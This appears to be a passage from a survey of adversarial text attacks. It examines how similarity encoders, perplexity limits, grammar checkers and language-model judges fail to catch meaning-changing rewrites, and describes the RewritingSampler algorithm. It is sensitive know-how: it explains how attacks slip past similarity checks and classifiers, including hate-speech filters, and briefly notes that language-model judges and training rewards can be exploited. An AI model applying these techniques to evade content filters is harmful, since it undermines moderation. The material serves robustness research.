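For these tests the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four of the five judges agreed. About 31% of the pairs from Quora are paraphrases, so a model that always answered yes would score about 31%. Both models scored close to that before training on PAWS. After training, BERT had largely learned to take word order into account, but the word-based model had learned almost nothing.

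USE and BERTScore also do poorly on these pairs. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* measured how often each gives a randomly chosen paraphrase a higher score than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase, where guessing would give 0.5. On ordinary Quora pairs, USE reached 0.827 and BERTScore 0.764. On PAWS, USE fell to 0.608 and BERTScore to 0.662.

This weakness matters more for sentence-level attacks than for synonym swaps. TextFooler leaves words where they are, so it never reverses who did what to whom. A program that can reorder the sentence can do this by accident, and a sum of word vectors would not reflect the change.

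### Negation and opposites

Many lists of stop words include "not". If those words are removed, "the film is good" and "the film is not good" have the same sum of word vectors and a similarity of 1. The similarity can stay high even if "not" is kept. If a sentence has ten other content words and all the word vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, adding "not" gives a cosine of √(10/11), or about 0.953, which still passes the stricter threshold of 0.95 in Xu and colleagues' threat model.

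Learned sentence vectors have trouble with negation too. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence announcing that extra funding "may be available" for grants to Fulbright scholars. Under SONAR, a sentence encoder, changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the reversed meaning scored as closer to the original than the harmless change of emphasis did. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) ran a simple negation test on a range of general-purpose encoders, and most failed.

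Antonyms cause similar trouble because they fit the same contexts. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) traces this to how the models are trained. USE is trained partly to predict a sentence from its neighbours, and BERT to predict missing words from the words around them. Both tasks lead to similar vectors for words that are interchangeable in context, whether or not they mean the same. USE gives "This movie is so good" a cosine similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty".

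Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, compared such errors systematically across 29 embedding models. They started from pairs of known paraphrases, such as "you need to get somebody like Warren to do it" and "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it." For one sentence of each pair, their program built a graph of who does what to whom, made one change to it, and turned it back into text. The first sentence about Warren became "you don't need to get somebody like Warren to do it". Two annotators checked 200 of the altered sentences and found that at least 98% had changed in meaning.

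A model failed when it scored the altered sentence at least as close to the original as the paraphrase.

| Change | Failures |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its antonym | 31% |
| A negation added or removed | 29% |
| Two participants swapped | 21% |
| A detail removed | 10% |
| A word replaced by a more general one | 9% |

In each of these failures, any threshold low enough to let the paraphrase through also lets through the sentence with the wrong meaning. This is a serious problem for sentence-level attacks, whose purpose is to find rewrites that look different from the original.

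The models did worst on the most varied paraphrases. Several scored above 0.95 on the combined measure when the paraphrases shared most of their words, but on more freely worded ones even the best model, sentence-t5-large, barely passed 0.80. General benchmark results only moderately predicted which models would do well. The tested model with the best overall rank on MTEB, a popular leaderboard for embeddings, came about 20th here.

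### One decisive word in a long text

The longer a text is, the less a single word affects its score. Suppose a text has n content words, with vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, and an attacker replaces k of them. If each new word has a cosine of c with the word it replaces, the similarity of the two sums is:

similarity = 1 − k(1 − c) / n

The table shows the result of replacing one word, with c = 0 for an unrelated word and an assumed c = 0.6 for an antonym.

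| Content words | One unrelated word | One antonym |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

If about half of all words are stop words, an MR review typically has ten content words and a full-length IMDB review has a hundred. In the short review, replacing one word with its antonym can reverse the verdict and still pass a threshold of 0.95. In the long one, an attacker could replace twelve words with their antonyms and score 0.952. Real word vectors overlap, which would raise these scores further.

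Better word vectors only partly solve the problem. Counter-fitting is meant to bring antonyms down to c = 0, which would be enough to detect the swap in the short review, but the long review would still score 0.99.

Sentence encoders are also affected by length. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* notes that TextFooler tries to avoid this problem by comparing only a window of 15 words around each substitution. That works when an attack changes one word at a time. When a rewrite moves clauses around, there is no single place to centre the window, and the only obvious alternative is to compare the original and the rewrite sentence by sentence.

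### Attacking the similarity model

An encoder that makes such mistakes can itself be attacked. John Morris, who led *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, studied such attacks in his own paper, *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*. He distinguishes first-order adversarial examples, which keep the original meaning and fool the classifier, from second-order ones, which change the meaning and fool the similarity model into accepting them.

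His main example comes from SNLI. The premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down" follows from it. Changing the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down" changed the classifier's prediction from entailment to contradiction, with 99.9% confidence. The new prediction is correct, but USE gave the two hypotheses a cosine similarity of 0.93, so an ordinary attack would have counted the new prediction as an error.

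To find out how easily such cases arise, Morris ran two attacks:

1. The first-order attack replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary database, until the classifier changes its answer. The similarity model has to score the result at or above a threshold ε.
2. The second-order attack ignores the classifier. It replaces words with antonyms from WordNet and succeeds if at least three words have changed while the similarity stays at or above ε.

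Both attacks use GPT-2 to reject words that are too improbable in context. In one successful second-order attack, a film review's phrase "may please those who love movies that blare with pop songs" was changed to "may displease those who hate" them, and "young" science fiction fans became "old". USE gave the original and altered versions a similarity score of 0.92.

Morris repeated both attacks at many values of the similarity threshold ε, mostly between 0.75 and 1. He plotted the first-order success rate against the second-order success rate and called the result the constraint robustness curve. For a good similarity model, the curve rises steeply, because loosening the threshold admits many real adversarial examples before it admits many false ones.

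The area under the curve summarises this in one number. Some attacks fail even with no similarity requirement, so Morris divides the area by the product of the two attacks' maximum success rates. The result, called the adjusted constraint C-statistic (ACCS), runs from 0 to 1. In his example, the area is 0.105 and the maximum rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so the ACCS is 0.105 / 0.21 = 0.5.

| Dataset, with BERT as the classifier | USE | BERTScore |
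|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.730 | 0.590 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.423 | 0.290 |
| MR (film reviews) | 0.383 | 0.382 |

USE did better than BERTScore for all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, though on MR with BERT the difference was negligible. This surprised Morris, since BERTScore had done better on PAWS and on a set of SNLI sentences with synonyms and antonyms swapped in. He suggests that BERTScore is better at detecting changes of one or two words and USE at detecting larger ones. If so, requiring at least three changes favoured USE.

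Morris also found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones, and inferred that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the classifier. This inference is weak because the success rate of a separate attack on the similarity model doesn't show what share of an ordinary attack's output has changed in meaning. Requiring three antonyms also makes the second-order attack harder than it needs to be, since one is often enough to reverse a review. Neither attack changes the word order, so the ACCS figures don't cover the errors most specific to sentence-level rewriting.

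### Scores against human judgement

Human ratings measure whether meaning survived more directly, and the results are less favourable. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) collected word swaps from four attacks on BERT. For each attack, crowd workers saw 100 swaps in context, with the changed word highlighted, and rated how far they agreed that the meaning had survived, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

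| Attack | Source of new words | Minimum USE cosine | Average rating | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 0.878 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | 0.2 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | 0.936 | 1.85 | 3% |

When Hauser and colleagues pooled all 400 swaps, the chance that people accepted a swap rose strongly with its USE score and with the cosine between the two words' counter-fitted vectors. Both scores therefore carry information about meaning, yet BAE, which had the strictest USE threshold, received the worst ratings.

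The likely explanation is that the two attacks draw on different candidates. BAE uses BERT to propose words that fit the gap, and many of these are antonyms or have some other unrelated meaning. Requiring a high sentence-similarity score then selects the candidates that barely change the sentence vector, which aren't necessarily synonyms. TextFooler starts with words that are already close in meaning, so it relies less on the sentence check. A threshold that works for one attack may therefore fail for another. This is a problem for attacks that rewrite whole sentences with a masked language model, because they use the same kind of candidates as BAE and can't check similarity word by word.

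Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many complete attacks were valid, meaning every swap was acceptable. If 24% of swaps are acceptable and swaps are independent, an attack with two swaps is valid about 6% of the time and one with three swaps about 1.4%. Averaging over the number of swaps each attack made, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes and about 1% of BAE's were valid. This is the basis for their claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks don't preserve meaning.

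That standard is harsh because one slightly awkward synonym invalidates the whole text, even if no reader would change its label. The result also depends on how the researchers asked the question. Hauser and colleagues argue that people shown two long texts that differ by a few words will call them similar without looking closely. But even on a much more lenient count, a large share of these examples would be spurious.

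Herel and colleagues had people compare whole texts and still found that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded. Five fluent English speakers rated whether each pair had a similar meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the researchers accepted pairs that averaged at least 2.5. The researchers blame the way encoders learn, and propose one that learns from labelled data. Their Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE) runs a sentence through seven small classifiers, trained on tasks such as entailment, sentiment and emotion, and averages the resulting vectors. Sentences that deserve opposite labels should then have different vectors. SPE lowers the cosine similarity between "so good" and "so bad" from 0.90 to 0.63, and raises that between "so good" and "so tasty" from 0.89 to 0.95.

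The researchers ran TextFooler with each encoder as its similarity check. In the table, "flipped" is the ordinary attack success rate, and "accepted" is the estimated rate after removing the examples that readers rejected.

| Dataset | USE: flipped | USE: accepted | SPE: flipped | SPE: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
| Hateful tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
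| Film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

USE did even worse on Yelp than the headline claim suggests. Readers accepted only 7.2 of every 90.5 apparent successes, rejecting about 92%. Yelp reviews are also by far the longest texts in the table, which fits the calculation about decisive words.

SPE is a clear improvement, but readers still rejected about 30% of its apparent successes on hateful tweets and film reviews, and more than half on offensive tweets and Yelp reviews.

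Two of SPE's seven classifiers learned from sentiment data, one of them from Yelp reviews. When SPE checks an attack on a sentiment classifier, the experiment therefore partly measures where two sentiment classifiers disagree. That could help catch rewrites that reverse a review's sentiment, but it offers less protection on tasks unlike those SPE was trained for. SPE is also unlikely to help much with word order. Its classifiers use fastText, which averages word vectors, so unless they also learn vectors for word sequences, they can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Herel and colleagues tested SPE only on attacks that replace single words.

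### Language models as judges

A language model that reads both sentences together avoids the weaknesses of comparing two vectors. It can account for word order and negation, and researchers can instruct it to check whether the sentences mean the same thing, not just whether they are similar. Recent studies report high agreement with human judgments, though the figures depend heavily on what the researchers compared.

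The highest figures come from studies that reword benchmark questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), human judgements matched an automatic equivalence check for 92.4% to 98.0% of paraphrases, depending on the dataset. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports 96.9% to 98.0% on 1,072 pairs, where annotators judged whether both versions "ask the exact same thing". The papers report identical figures for the datasets SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, so they may not be independent evidence.

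Both studies tested only paraphrases that the automatic check had already accepted. Their figures show that few of these were bad, but not how many good paraphrases the check rejected or how well it would work on rewrites chosen to fool a classifier. Even 97% may not be enough for an attack. Suppose 30 of 1,000 accepted rewrites deserve a new label. A classifier that is right 98% of the time will make about 19 real errors and correctly change the label about 29 times. Both would count as successes for the attack, so about 60% of its apparent successes would be spurious.

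Sharma and colleagues provide a more relevant test because they sampled the output of actual attacks. Two annotators applied the judge's criteria to 150 examples, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On equivalence, the judge's kappa was 0.680 with one annotator and 0.639 with the other. This agreement is substantial, but the judge could still be making many errors. The judge agreed more closely with the annotators on whether an answer was faithful to its source, with kappas of 0.799 and 0.860.

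Agreement on finer distinctions is lower. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two language models scored how closely the answers in sets of five agreed in meaning. Their scores matched those of two human experts exactly 66% of the time and were within one point 91% of the time. The model with 72 billion parameters correlated with the experts about as well as the one with 7 billion. The judges in these studies are generally much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

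A judge can also be sensitive to the wording of its own instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) paraphrased the instructions given to several language-model judges and found that their verdicts often changed from one version to the next. The paraphrases had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, while human raters rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100. An attacker who can query the judge could exploit this sensitivity to look for second-order adversarial examples, as Morris did with USE.

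Human disagreement limits how well any judge can do. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators checked several types of paraphrase and agreed poorly on synonym substitutions and on changes between active and passive voice. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, not what it meant.

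## Grammatical quality: measuring whether a sentence is well formed

Researchers who want rewrites to be well formed first have to define "well formed", which can refer to several properties. Grammaticality is not the easiest of these to compute.

### Grammaticality, acceptability, fluency and probability

A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language, and acceptable to the extent that speakers rate it as good. *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016) treats grammaticality as a theoretical property that nobody can observe directly, and speakers' ratings as the main evidence for it. The ratings are imperfect because people also mark a sentence down for being implausible or hard to follow.

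Fluency is a looser term for how well a sentence reads. In *R&R*, the successor to the RewritingSampler paper, Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to rate fluency from 1 to 5, where 1 is a bad sentence, 3 is a meaningful sentence with a few grammar errors, and 5 is a perfect sentence.

A sentence's probability is the likelihood a language model assigns to that exact string of words. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished probability from grammaticality in 1957 with the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It is meaningless and was unlikely to have been said before, but English speakers recognise it as grammatical, unlike "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless".

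An ungrammatical sentence can also be more probable than a grammatical one. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, found that GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". People usually talk about one moon, so "moon" is more common than "moons", and here that outweighs the wrong verb form.

### What the perplexity ratio permits

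In the sentence-level threat model of Xu and colleagues, a rewrite is acceptable only if its perplexity is at most λ times the original's. A fixed ceiling would work poorly because ordinary texts vary widely in perplexity. In *R&R*, the average perplexity of unaltered texts is about 29 for AG News and 194 for the film reviews in MR (converted from the logarithms in the paper). A ceiling of 100 would reject a typical unaltered film review and let an attacker more than triple the perplexity of a typical news story.

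Requiring a minimum raw probability would work even worse. Lau and colleagues point out that the probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences could have a probability of 0.01 or more. Perplexity avoids this problem by averaging over the length of the text.

For an original and a rewrite with the same number of word-pieces, n, the condition on perplexity is equivalent to:

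p(u) ≥ p(x) / λⁿ

With λ = 2, the probability may halve for every word-piece, so a ten-piece rewrite can be 1,024 times less probable than the original. With λ = 5, it can be almost ten million times less probable. RewritingSampler replaces word-pieces one for one, so its rewrites are the same length as the originals.

The formula limits only the total fall in probability, so a single error can account for all of the permitted fall. Suppose a gross error replaces a word-piece of probability one in ten with one of probability one in a billion, and nothing else changes. The probability of the text then falls by a factor of 100 million. The table shows the effect at the average text lengths that Xu and colleagues give.

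| Text | Word-pieces | Perplexity multiplied by | Such errors allowed at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hypothesis | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| MR review | 24 | 2.15 | 0 |
| AG News story | 54 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Yelp review | 182 | 1.11 | 6 |
| IMDB review | 305 | 1.06 | 11 |

These figures are approximate because GPT-2 splits words differently from BERT, and a real error usually makes the next few words harder to predict too. But replacing unusual words with common ones elsewhere in the text can leave room for more errors.

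Some published rewrites contain gross errors. One replaces "leave" with "major", producing "the first player to major the World Series champion Boston Red Sox". Setting a separate minimum probability for each word would catch many such errors, but it would also reject correct words that are rare.

### Rare words, tweets and the choice of scoring model

Perplexity penalises rare words, even in well-formed sentences. Lau and colleagues compare "I saw a cat" with "I saw a yak", which are about equally acceptable. If "yak" is 1,000 times less probable than "cat", replacing "cat" with "yak" multiplies the perplexity of this four-word sentence by the fourth root of 1,000, or about 5.6. The new sentence would fail even the looser setting of λ = 5, although it contains no error.

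One correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = (log p(s) − log p₁(s)) / n

Here p₁(s) is the probability the sentence would have if someone drew each word at random according to its overall frequency. If "yak" is 1,000 times rarer than "cat" both in general and after "I saw a", the two effects cancel out, and "I saw a yak" gets the same score as "I saw a cat". The threat model does not make this correction, so it favours common words even where a rare one is more accurate.

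On AG News, RewritingSampler's sentences had lower perplexity ratios than TextFooler's, which Xu and colleagues interpret as better grammar. But RewritingSampler draws its replacements from words to which BERT assigns high probability in context, so its output would tend to be more predictable even if its grammar were no better.

The scores also depend on the language model that computes them. The 2020 paper used GPT-2, which is independent of the classifier under attack. In *R&R*, the group switched to a fine-tuned BERT run as a decoder, which predicts each word only from the words before it, mainly because it shares a vocabulary with the BERT model that proposes replacements. Perplexities from the two models aren't comparable, so a rewrite that passes at λ = 2 under one may fail under the other. The R&R attack also favours rewrites with low perplexity under BERT, which partly explains its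 good results on that measure.

Perplexity was particularly hard to interpret for tweets. On a dataset of hateful tweets, TextFooler's successful rewrites had an average perplexity of about 34 and R&R's about 58, yet human raters found R&R's more fluent, by 3.94 to 3.61. Xu and colleagues attributed this partly to the original tweets, which had an average perplexity of about 26 where TextFooler succeeded and about 51 where R&R did. If these figures all refer to the attacks on BERT, TextFooler multiplied perplexity by about 1.3 and R&R by about 1.1, so R&R does better by this ratio, as it did with the human raters.

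Raters gave their highest fluency score, 4.41, to the CLARE attack, even though its rewrites had a perplexity of about 54. Xu and colleagues suspect that noisy text from Twitter makes the automatic measures malfunction. One post in the dataset tells someone to "go back under your rock u irrelevant party puppet". A model trained on edited English would probably assign a higher probability to "you" than to "u", though "u" is normal in a tweet. But the noise doesn't show in the average perplexity of the unaltered tweets, which is only about 35, perhaps because Xu and colleagues had fine-tuned their scoring model on the same dataset.

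### Alternatives to perplexity

LanguageTool is a free grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules for English, supplemented by statistics on unusual word sequences. Morris and colleagues ran it on original and altered texts, and it found more errors in the altered version for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328, and errors like "a grates, lanky flick" rose from 20 to 294.

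LanguageTool counts errors instead of averaging over the text, so it still detects a single mistake in a 300-word review. It doesn't flag rare words such as "yak" as errors. However, it can only catch the kinds of errors its developers anticipated, and it works poorly on the MR reviews, which are in lower case with punctuation separated from the words.

Requiring rewrites to pass the grammar checker lowered the attack's success rate only slightly. Morris and colleagues added the checker to a version of TextFooler that already had strict limits on similarity. Removing the checker raised the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 11.6%, whereas removing the limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9%. On each of the five datasets, removing the checker added less than two percentage points. The checker may have a larger effect on attacks that restructure sentences, because restructuring can introduce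 more kinds of error than swapping synonyms.

Another option is to train a classifier on acceptability judgements. The usual training data is CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which contains 10,657 example sentences from linguists, labelled as acceptable or not. These labels are open to dispute. Lappin and Lau report in *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars* that when five linguistics PhD students re-rated 200 of the sentences, their majority verdict differed from the label for 13%.

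An acceptability classifier is a text classifier, so an attacker can fool it too. In one example from *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019), a classifier trained on CoLA rejected "terry delighted." but accepted the same words with a semicolon in place of the full stop. An attack that tries many rewrites against an acceptability classifier could find such mistakes by accident. The risk is greater if the classifier is also used to train the attack. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) trains a paraphrasing model with a reward for producing valid adversarial examples, and a model trained this way can learn to exploit whatever the reward doesn't measure.

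Masked language models offer a further score, pseudo-perplexity. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes the underlying method, which hides each word-piece in turn and records the probability the model gives it, based on everything else in the sentence. *SLING* (2022), a set of grammar tests for Chinese, gives the formula:

pseudo-perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | all the other pieces) )

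The score is called "pseudo" because these probabilities don't multiply to the probability of the sentence. The method also inflates the scores of words that the model has to split. BERT splits "hyperparameter" into "hyper", "##para" and "##meter", and the middle piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, improved the results by also hiding all the later pieces of the same word. Pseudo-perplexity is also a weak check on rewrites produced by a masked model, because the sampler chooses words that fit their context according to the model, which is close to what the score measures.

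Researchers can also ask a language model whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues argue that this underestimates the model's knowledge of grammar, since a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" couldn't answer. That objection matters to linguists studying the model, but filtering rewrites requires only correct answers. The critical studies that Hu and colleagues cite are from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Researchers could also show the model both the original and the rewrite and ask whether the changes introduced any errors, which is the question Morris and colleagues recommend for human judges.

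### The dispute over string probability

Using perplexity to enforce grammar assumes that a sentence's probability helps indicate whether it is grammatical, which linguists have debated since Chomsky. He observed that simple models based on counts of word pairs give both "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its scrambled version a probability of zero, and concluded that probabilistic models can't capture grammar. Lappin and Lau describe how Fernando Pereira replied in 2000 with an improved model that grouped words into classes and allowed for unseen pairs. Trained on newspaper text, it gave the grammatical version a significantly higher probability than the scrambled one.

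Lau, Clark and Lappin used probability to predict how people rate sentences. They machine-translated text into another language and back to produce flawed sentences, then had crowd workers rate them. SLOR scores from a recurrent neural network correlated with the average ratings at 0.57 for English and between 0.60 and 0.69 for German, Spanish and Russian. Their best model had a lower correlation, 0.49, on examples from a syntax textbook. The results on translated sentences probably better indicate how such scores would perform on an attack's output, which also contains a mixture of machine-made errors.

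*Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, a critique by Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, compared the network with linguists' yes-or-no judgements. The linguists' judgements correlated with crowd ratings at 0.71 on examples from a linguistics journal and 0.87 on the textbook examples, while the network's scores correlated at 0.40 and 0.51. Lappin and Lau replied that this compared a working model with a set of human answers. Nobody had built a rule-based grammar that could be tested in the same way.

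Hu and colleagues offer a theory of when probability is informative. They suppose that a writer has a message m in mind and usually expresses it grammatically, but with a small probability ε makes an error. For a grammatical sentence and a version with one error, the theory gives approximately:

log p(grammatical) ≈ log P(m)

log p(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

Linguists test language models on minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in a single error and otherwise mean the same. They do this because subtracting one sentence's log-probability from the other's removes the effect of the message and leaves only the effect of the error. Without such matching, differences between messages can outweigh the difference in grammar.

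Hu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B fit this account. On minimal pairs in English, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. The researchers then pooled the sentences and measured how often a random grammatical one outscored a random ungrammatical one, where guessing would give 0.5. No version of the score, including SLOR, exceeded 0.75.

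Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, object that minimal pairs assume what they are supposed to show. If grammar is the only thing that varies, any drop in probability will seem to be about grammar. They took 50 ordinary sentences, spoiled the ending of each in several ways, and measured how surprising eight models found the results. For example, one sentence ended in "a glass of cold water", and they changed its last two words to:

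- "water cold", which is ungrammatical
- "cold tears", which is grammatical but odd in practice
- "cold laptops", which is grammatical but makes no sense

All eight models assigned lower probability to the "laptops" type than to the ungrammatical "water cold" type. For seven of them, the "tears" type was statistically indistinguishable from the "water cold" type, and the eighth assigned the "tears" type a lower probability. A fall in probability therefore doesn't show what kind of fault caused it. The test used only one kind of grammatical error, a swap of the last two words, and other errors might lower the probability more.

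These results are compatible with Hu and colleagues' theory, since "a glass of cold laptops" expresses a much less probable message. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a measure that needs such careful matching counts as evidence of grammatical knowledge.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, looked for grammaticality in the internal states of 25 models instead of using probability. They averaged the internal vectors of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the averages to classify new sentences. The method detected a grammatical contrast in 13% to 94% of 67 test sets, depending on the model, and larger models generally did better. To rule out probability as the explanation, they repeated the experiment, computing the difference between averages from improbable grammatical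 sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the models represent something about grammar apart from probability, though the signal also responded to some differences in plausibility. Classifying single sentences this way was generally less accurate than comparing the probabilities of minimal pairs, so it isn't yet a better filter.

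For attacks on classifiers, the dispute is a reason to compare each rewrite with its own original, as the perplexity ratio does. But a sentence-level rewrite and its original are rarely a minimal pair, and changes in content affect the ratio as well as changes in grammar. A filter that rejects both "cold laptops" and "water cold" as rewrites of "cold water" does little harm, since neither is a good paraphrase. It is more serious when a rewrite with a new grammatical error passes because its message is more commonplace than the original's, as happens when "The moons emerge" becomes "The moon emerge".

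### When an attacker needs good grammar

How grammatical a paraphrase must be depends on who or what will read it. A plagiarist needs grammar good enough to satisfy a teacher, while someone posting abuse can even misspell words, as long as readers can tell which words were meant.

An attacker trying to get past a program that removes improbable words needs predictable wording, so an ungrammatical but predictable phrase may work better than a correct but unusual one. Researchers who generate rewrites to test a classifier should make them resemble the text it will handle in use. For a news classifier that means edited prose, but a hate-speech filter also has to work on posts that spell "you" as "u".

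## Sampling rewrites from a masked language model

Similarity scores and perplexity can only assess existing sentences, so an attack also needs a way to generate new ones. Lists of synonyms will never yield "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership". A masked language model such as BERT might, because it predicts words that fit the rest of the sentence, whether or not they resemble the word they replace. Xu and colleagues used this idea to build conditional BERT sampling, a general procedure that uses a second set of weights to steer BERT's predictions towards sentences that meet a chosen condition. In the version called RewritingSampler, the condition is that the new sentence stays close in meaning to the original.

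### The algorithm, with one step worked out

RewritingSampler works like this:

1. Start with a copy of the original sentence, split into BERT's word-pieces.
2. Pick a position at random and put a mask there.
3. Run BERT once, which gives a probability for each of the roughly 30,000 word-pieces that could fill the gap.
4. For each candidate, work out how similar the completed sentence would be to the original, and turn that similarity into a weight.
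5. Multiply each candidate's probability by its weight, and draw one candidate at random in proportion to the products.
6. Put the drawn piece in the gap and go back to step 2.

The weights in step 4 are the enforcing distribution, and the products in step 5, scaled to add up to 1, are the proposal distribution. The general procedure allows a rule for rejecting the drawn word, but RewritingSampler always accepts it.

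The formula for the weight is:

weight = exp(−κ · max(0, σ − similarity))

The similarity is the cosine between the summed GloVe vectors of the two sentences, as in the sentence-level threat model. Every candidate that reaches the threshold σ gets a weight of 1. Below the threshold, the weight falls exponentially at a rate set by κ.

Suppose κ is 1,000, σ is 0.95, and only three candidates are worth considering.

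| Candidate | BERT's probability | Similarity | Weight | Product | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.930 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000001 | almost 0% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.949 | 0.37 | 0.074 | 60% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.951 | 1 | 0.050 | 40% |

BERT assigns A by far the highest probability, but A misses the threshold by 0.02, which multiplies its weight by e⁻²⁰. B misses by 0.001, which divides its weight by about 2.7. Its weight is still larger than C's because BERT assigns B four times the probability of C.

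The sampler can still choose a candidate whose similarity is below the threshold σ. If σ were 0.98, all three candidates would fall short and all three weights would be minute. But the sampler must choose one, and only the ratios between the products matter, so it would choose C about 65% of the time and B about 35%. The enforcing distribution can make a bad candidate unlikely compared with a better one, but it can't reject them all. It also doesn't reward similarity above the threshold. With σ at its earlier value, a similarity of 0.951 counts for as much as 0.999, so the distribution doesn't favour candidates closer to the original until similarity has fallen to σ.

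Step 4 always measures similarity to the original, not to the sentence from the previous step. Otherwise, many small changes could add up to a completely different text. Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, ran BERT without this comparison, masking and redrawing one random word-piece at a time. After 10,000 steps, a sentence about an overnight train rattling through the mountains had become a news item about police and "sexual predators" at a medical centre. Comparing each rewrite with the original prevents this kind of drift in topic. It does much less to stop a sentence's claim from changing, because a sum of word vectors ignores word order and changes little when one word in a long text is replaced by its antonym.

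How well the weight preserves meaning also depends on its formula. *Attacking Text Classifiers via Sentence Rewriting Sampler* (Xu and Veeramachaneni, 2021), an earlier version of the R&R paper, changed the weight to exp(−w · max(0, φ − similarity)²), with w at 1,000 and φ at 1. Squaring a small gap makes it much smaller, so the penalty is milder. In the example above, this formula would select A about 19% of the time instead of almost never. The sampler also had a rule for refusing words. Without it, the average similarity of the AG News rewrites under the Universal Sentence Encoder dropped from 0.82 to 0.43, so the milder weights alone did not preserve meaning. That result doesn't carry over directly to the 2020 sampler, whose weights are far stricter near the threshold.

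### Word-pieces, blocks and names

Step 4 requires computing 30,000 similarities for every word-piece the sampler replaces. GloVe has vectors for 400,000 whole words, but BERT works with word-pieces, and a candidate piece can combine with its neighbours to form a new word. A program would therefore have to assemble the words of 30,000 slightly different sentences and look up their vectors, one sentence at a time. A 50-piece news story can need about 5,000 replacements, or 150 million such sentences.

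Xu and colleagues avoid this by training a vector for each word-piece, so that the vectors of a word's pieces add up to roughly the GloVe vector of the word. The vectors for "flight" and "##less", for instance, should add up to the vector for "flightless". Training adjusts the piece vectors to minimise the total absolute error over the words of the dataset:

minimise ‖E(w) − T(w) E′‖₁

E(w) contains the GloVe vectors of the words, E′ contains the piece vectors, and T(w) records which pieces make up each word. The sampler can then sum the vectors of the unchanged pieces once and add the total to each of the 30,000 rows of E′, which gives the vector of every candidate sentence in a single operation.

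The shortcut is approximate, since a fragment gets the same vector in every word that contains it. It also doesn't ensure that the fragments form a real word, and one rewrite of a football report turned the kicker David Akers into "Davidritzkers".

Changing one piece at a time makes some rewrites almost unreachable. If the sampler masks "i" in "i am", BERT will almost certainly predict "i" again because of the "am", and the same problem occurs when it masks "am". Block sampling replaces several pieces in one step, so "i am" can become "you are".

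The words sampled for a block still have to fit together. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) explains that sampling several masked words separately treats them as independent given the visible text, which they generally aren't. For example, "i am" and "you are" might both fit the gap, but independent sampling could produce "i are". Xu and Veeramachaneni fill the masks in a block one at a time, so each choice can depend on the previous ones.

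Names need separate protection because the sampler removes them more easily than it adds them, and losing one can change the meaning drastically. Xu and colleagues use Stanza to find names in the text. If the chosen position holds the last occurrence of a name, the sampler skips that step. A name can therefore move only if the sampler adds it in the new place before removing it from the old one.

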